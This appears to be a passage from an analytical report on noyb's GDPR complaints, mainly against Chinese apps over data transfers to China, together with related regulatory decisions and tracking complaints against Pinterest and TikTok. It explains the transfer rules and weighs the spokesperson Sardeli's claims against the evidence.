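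noyb opposes the package and objects in particular to a narrower definition of personal data, which could take some information outside the GDPR altogether. The European Data Protection Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor share part of this concern. In a joint opinion of 11 February 2026, they supported simpler rules but warned that the proposal would narrow the scope of data protection, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*.

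The Omnibus was still a proposal when noyb published its annual report in 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it before it becomes law. noyb says it may ask a court to annul parts of the Omnibus if they adopt it, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights separately protects personal data.

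## Complaints against Chinese apps and online tracking

Sardeli has commented more often on Chinese apps than on AI. On 16 January 2025, noyb filed six complaints accusing TikTok, AliExpress, SHEIN, Temu, WeChat and Xiaomi of illegally sending Europeans' data to China. She is the only person quoted in noyb's press release, *TikTok, AliExpress, SHEIN & Co surrender Europeans’ data to authoritarian China* (2025).

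noyb filed two of the complaints in Greece, against TikTok and Xiaomi. The Temu complaint went to Austria, the WeChat complaint to the Netherlands, the AliExpress complaint to Belgium and the SHEIN complaint to Italy, according to CyberInsider's *GDPR complaints filed against TikTok, Xiaomi over data transfers*. Sardeli trained in Greece, but this does not show that she wrote the two Greek complaints. The TikTok user whom noyb represents lives in Athens, which is enough to explain the choice of country. The complaint names no author. In one place it calls the Greek regulator "the Garante", which is the name of the Italian one, so noyb probably adapted the same text for several countries.

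### When data may leave the EU

The GDPR allows companies to send personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only if they meet one of the conditions in its Chapter V. Remote access counts as sending, so if an engineer in Beijing opens a file of personal data on a server in Dublin, the company has transferred that data to China.

The simplest condition is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission declares that a country protects personal data well enough. Companies can then send data there without extra safeguards. The Commission has adopted such decisions for Japan, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States, among others, but not for China.

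Companies usually rely on standard contractual clauses to transfer data to countries without an adequacy decision. In these clauses, which the Commission wrote, the recipient promises to follow European rules. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, so if Chinese law requires the recipient to give data to the police, the recipient's promise does not bind the police.

The EU's highest court addressed this problem in 2020, in a case about transfers of Schrems's data to the United States. It ruled that a company using the clauses must check whether the law of the destination country undermines them. The company does this in a transfer impact assessment, which must show that the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. This requires enforceable rights, an effective legal remedy, and legal limits on access by police and security agencies.

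If the assessment finds a gap, the company has to close it with additional safeguards or stop the transfer. Encryption can work if a Chinese company only stores the data and the key stays in Europe, but it is of little use when staff in China need to read the data.

Article 49 also includes exceptions, such as for transfers necessary for a contract with the person concerned. A hotel in Shanghai, for example, needs the name of a guest who has booked a room. These exceptions do not require equivalent protection in the destination country, which later became important in the Temu case.

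### Sardeli's argument about China

Sardeli called it "crystal clear" that China, as "an authoritarian surveillance state", does not protect data as well as the EU. She concluded that the transfers were "clearly unlawful" and had to stop immediately. She also said Chinese companies have "no choice but to comply" when the government asks them for data.

In its TikTok complaint, noyb (2025) cited Article 35 of China's Data Security Law, which requires organisations to cooperate when security authorities need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. noyb added that legal scholars are unsure whether China's privacy law binds the intelligence services. China has no independent data protection authority, and its main internet regulator is closely tied to the government. noyb also cited the World Justice Project's rule of law index, which ranked China 139th of 142 countries for fundamental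 rights.

noyb overstates part of this. Its press release claims that Chinese data protection laws do not limit the authorities' access "in any way", but Article 35, as quoted in the complaint, tells the authorities to act legally and follow strict approval procedures. Still, approval by another part of the state is not the independent control that EU law requires, so noyb's conclusion is more convincing than its wording. noyb also suggests that the article covers data processed outside China, mainly because it refers to "pulling" data without specifying where the data are. That is thin evidence for such a broad power.

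As evidence of what happens in practice, noyb cited Xiaomi's transparency reports for 2020 to 2022, which show that Chinese authorities made thousands of requests for user data and that Xiaomi almost always complied. This supports Sardeli's view that Chinese companies rarely refuse. It is much weaker evidence of a risk to Europeans, because noyb does not show that any of the requests concerned a European user. Xiaomi has a large home market, so most of the requests were presumably about people in China. The size of that market could also explain why European authorities sent Xiaomi only a few requests in those years.

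The complaint against TikTok also relies on Xiaomi's figures. According to noyb, TikTok's parent company ByteDance publishes no similar figures but "very likely" receives many requests, because the same laws apply to it.

Armangau reports in *New GDPR complaints against Chinese Big Tech* that TikTok denied this, saying the Chinese government had never asked it for European user data and that it would refuse if asked. This contradicts Sardeli's claim that Chinese companies have no choice. Xiaomi said its privacy policy complied with the GDPR and that it would cooperate with any authority. It also told Silicon Republic that it stores and processes data "in compliance with local laws". That does not answer noyb's complaint, which is about what Chinese law makes companies do. The other four companies did not reply to Euronews.

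### What noyb has to prove

To prove that each of the six companies broke the GDPR, noyb first has to establish that the company sends data to China, since a general argument about Chinese law is not enough. AliExpress, SHEIN, TikTok and Xiaomi say so in their privacy policies, and TikTok lists China among the countries where its group companies have "limited remote access" to user data. Temu and WeChat mention only unnamed countries outside the EU, but noyb infers from their corporate structures that China is probably one of them.

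The complainants had asked all six companies where their data went. None gave an adequate answer, according to noyb. The TikTok user downloaded her data from the app and found no information about transfers. She then sent a formal request in August 2024, and TikTok referred her to its privacy policy and the same download. Such a reply may violate the right of access, but it is not evidence that the data went to China.

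Once a transfer is established, the company has to show that it is legal. noyb therefore does not need to show that a Chinese official has read a European's messages, and TikTok's statement that nobody has asked for such data is not a complete defence. However, the companies may be sending different data, for different reasons and with different safeguards. A delivery address raises different questions from fitness app records, the subject of noyb's (2025) complaint against Xiaomi. The authorities have to examine these differences, which Sardeli's statements leave out.

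### Ireland's separate case against TikTok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had been investigating TikTok's transfers to China since September 2021, so noyb's complaint did not prompt its case. In a decision of 30 April 2025, it fined TikTok €530 million and ordered the company to suspend the transfers unless it brought its processing into compliance by a deadline. This was the first enforcement action by an EU authority over transfers to a country other than the United States, according to IAPP's *Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban*.

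The authority found that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" equivalent protection for data that its staff in China could access remotely. TikTok's own assessment had identified Chinese laws that differ materially from EU standards, including the National Intelligence Law and the Cybersecurity Law. This supports Sardeli's concern about those laws, but the violation was TikTok's inadequate assessment, and the authority did not need to find that the Chinese government had obtained anyone's data. Under the decision, another company could still comply by doing a better assessment or using stronger safeguards, although this would be difficult.

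TikTok announced an appeal, arguing that the decision concerned "a select period from years ago" and did not fully consider Project Clover, its programme for storing European data in Europe and restricting access to it. The authority had already explained in its account of the decision that it considered those changes and still found a suspension order necessary.

TikTok had maintained during the investigation that it did not store European data on servers in China. In July 2025 the authority opened a new inquiry into such storage (Data Protection Commission, *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers*, 2025). Meanwhile, an Irish court temporarily suspended the measures from the first decision. According to the Berlin data protection authority (BlnBDI, 2025), TikTok could continue its transfers but had to inform European users about the case. The transfers were still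 going on in December 2025, eleven months after Sardeli demanded that they end immediately.

### The Temu decision and the other five complaints

noyb asked the authorities to suspend the transfers and impose fines. It calculated the maximum fines from the ceiling of 4% of annual revenue:

- AliExpress: 4% of €3.68 billion, or about €147 million
- Temu: 4% of €33.84 billion, or about €1.35 billion

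Temu has not been fined so far. The Austrian authority dismissed the complaint against it on 3 August 2026, according to noyb's case log. It considered the data transfer legal under the Article 49 exception for performing a contract. The decision contradicts Sardeli's claim that such transfers are "clearly unlawful", but the authority did not necessarily find Chinese law adequate, because the exception applies even without equivalent protection.

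The exception makes sense for an online shop. If a customer in Vienna orders a jacket from a seller in Guangzhou, somebody in China may need the delivery address. The contract seems less likely to require sending other data, such as a record of every product the customer looked at. noyb had also argued in the TikTok complaint that, according to the GDPR's recitals, this exception is for occasional transfers. That argument applies here too, because a large shop processes orders every day.

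noyb had four weeks to appeal. Its log still listed the case as pending in November 2026 but did not record an appeal. AliExpress and SHEIN also sell goods, so they could use the same defence for their orders. TikTok would have more difficulty explaining why somebody in Athens cannot watch videos unless staff in China have access to her data.

On 5 May 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced an inquiry into data transfers by SHEIN's Irish company in *DPC Opens Inquiry into Infinite Styles Services Co. Ltd. (SHEIN Ireland)* (2026). Its deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said that complaints to other European authorities had helped draw attention to transfers to China. He did not name noyb, but its SHEIN complaint in Italy was probably one of them. That complaint is against a company in Singapore and was still pending in May 2025, according to noyb's *C093-02 Roadget Business Pte.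 Ltd*.

The AliExpress case moved from Belgium to the Netherlands. According to noyb's *C093-01 Alibaba.com Singapore E-Commerce Private Limited*, the Belgian authority first had to ask which company controlled the data and where it was based; by August 2025, the Dutch authority was considered the lead. The case was still pending that November. The WeChat complaint started in the Netherlands, where it had a case handler by April 2025 but no decision by May, according to noyb's *C093-05 Tencent International Service Europe B.V*.

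Xiaomi gave its user a list of recipients and a copy of its standard contractual clauses in March 2025, two months after the complaint. The Greek authority then asked the company for its position. noyb's *C093-06 Xiaomi Singapore Pte. Ltd* listed the case as pending in early 2026. In the TikTok case, the Greek authority refused to show noyb the documents but forwarded its correspondence with the company three weeks later. noyb's *C093-04 ByteDance Ltd* listed that complaint as pending in May 2025.

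### The follow-up on access requests

SHEIN, Temu and Xiaomi gave the complainants more information after January 2025. On 17 July, noyb filed new complaints against the other three, this time over the right of access. Sardeli, again quoted in noyb's press release, accused technology companies of collecting as much data as possible while they "vehemently refuse" to give users full access.

TikTok gave one user only part of their data, in a form the user could not understand. AliExpress sent another user a file that opened only once, and WeChat did not reply to the third. When the TikTok and AliExpress users asked further questions, the companies repeated their privacy policies. Sardeli said that users are entitled to "specific information" about their own data, and that a large number of requests is no excuse for withholding it.

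This argument is stronger than the one about transfers. A general privacy policy cannot replace a copy of the person's own data, and an authority can check whether a file is missing or broken without assessing the Chinese legal system. CADE's *Noyb files GDPR complaints against TikTok, AliExpress, and WeChat over data access* reports that Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it complies with local privacy laws, while TikTok and AliExpress did not comment. CADE also mentions that an earlier noyb complaint against Netflix led to a fine of €4.75 million, far below the €147 million that noyb again gave as the maximum for AliExpress.

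noyb filed the new complaints in Greece, Belgium and the Netherlands. It chose Belgium for AliExpress because the company has its European hub in Liège, as TelecomLead's *Noyb files complaints against AliExpress, TikTok and WeChat* explains. The Greek authority forwarded the TikTok complaint to Ireland in October 2025, according to noyb's *C100-03 ByteDance Ltd*. This was a setback for noyb, which had argued in the transfer complaint that TikTok's Irish address was only a "letterbox" at a law firm and that Greece should decide. The TikTok case was still pending in August 2026. The WeChat case was pending that November, after noyb had sent the Dutch authority another submission in June.

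### Tracking by Pinterest and TikTok

Sardeli's first known case as a noyb spokesperson is the October 2024 complaint against Pinterest over tracking for personalised advertising. Pinterest has about 130 million users in the EU and turns tracking on by default. It relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis, so users who do not want tracking have to object. noyb argues that Pinterest must get users' consent first.

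The 2023 court ruling against Meta's personalised advertising gives the complaint good support. Sardeli's accusation that Pinterest tracks people "secretly" is more debatable because users can turn the tracking off, though those who never open the settings may not know about it. noyb also alleges that Pinterest failed to tell the complainant which categories of data it had shared with other companies. It wants Pinterest to answer the access request fully and delete the data it processed illegally.

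In December 2025 noyb accused TikTok of tracking people in other apps, including the gay dating app Grindr, without valid consent (Gülen, 2025, *TikTok accused of sending European user data to China again*). Using Grindr can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data apply. Sardeli also commented on this case (Kizhakedath, *noyb files GDPR complaints over TikTok’s alleged cross-app tracking*).

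noyb also complained about Grindr itself and AppsFlyer, a company that measures how people use apps and respond to advertising. It wants all three companies to stop the illegal processing, and it wants TikTok to give the user the information missing from its answer to the access request. As with Pinterest, noyb combined an objection to tracking with a request for information about it.
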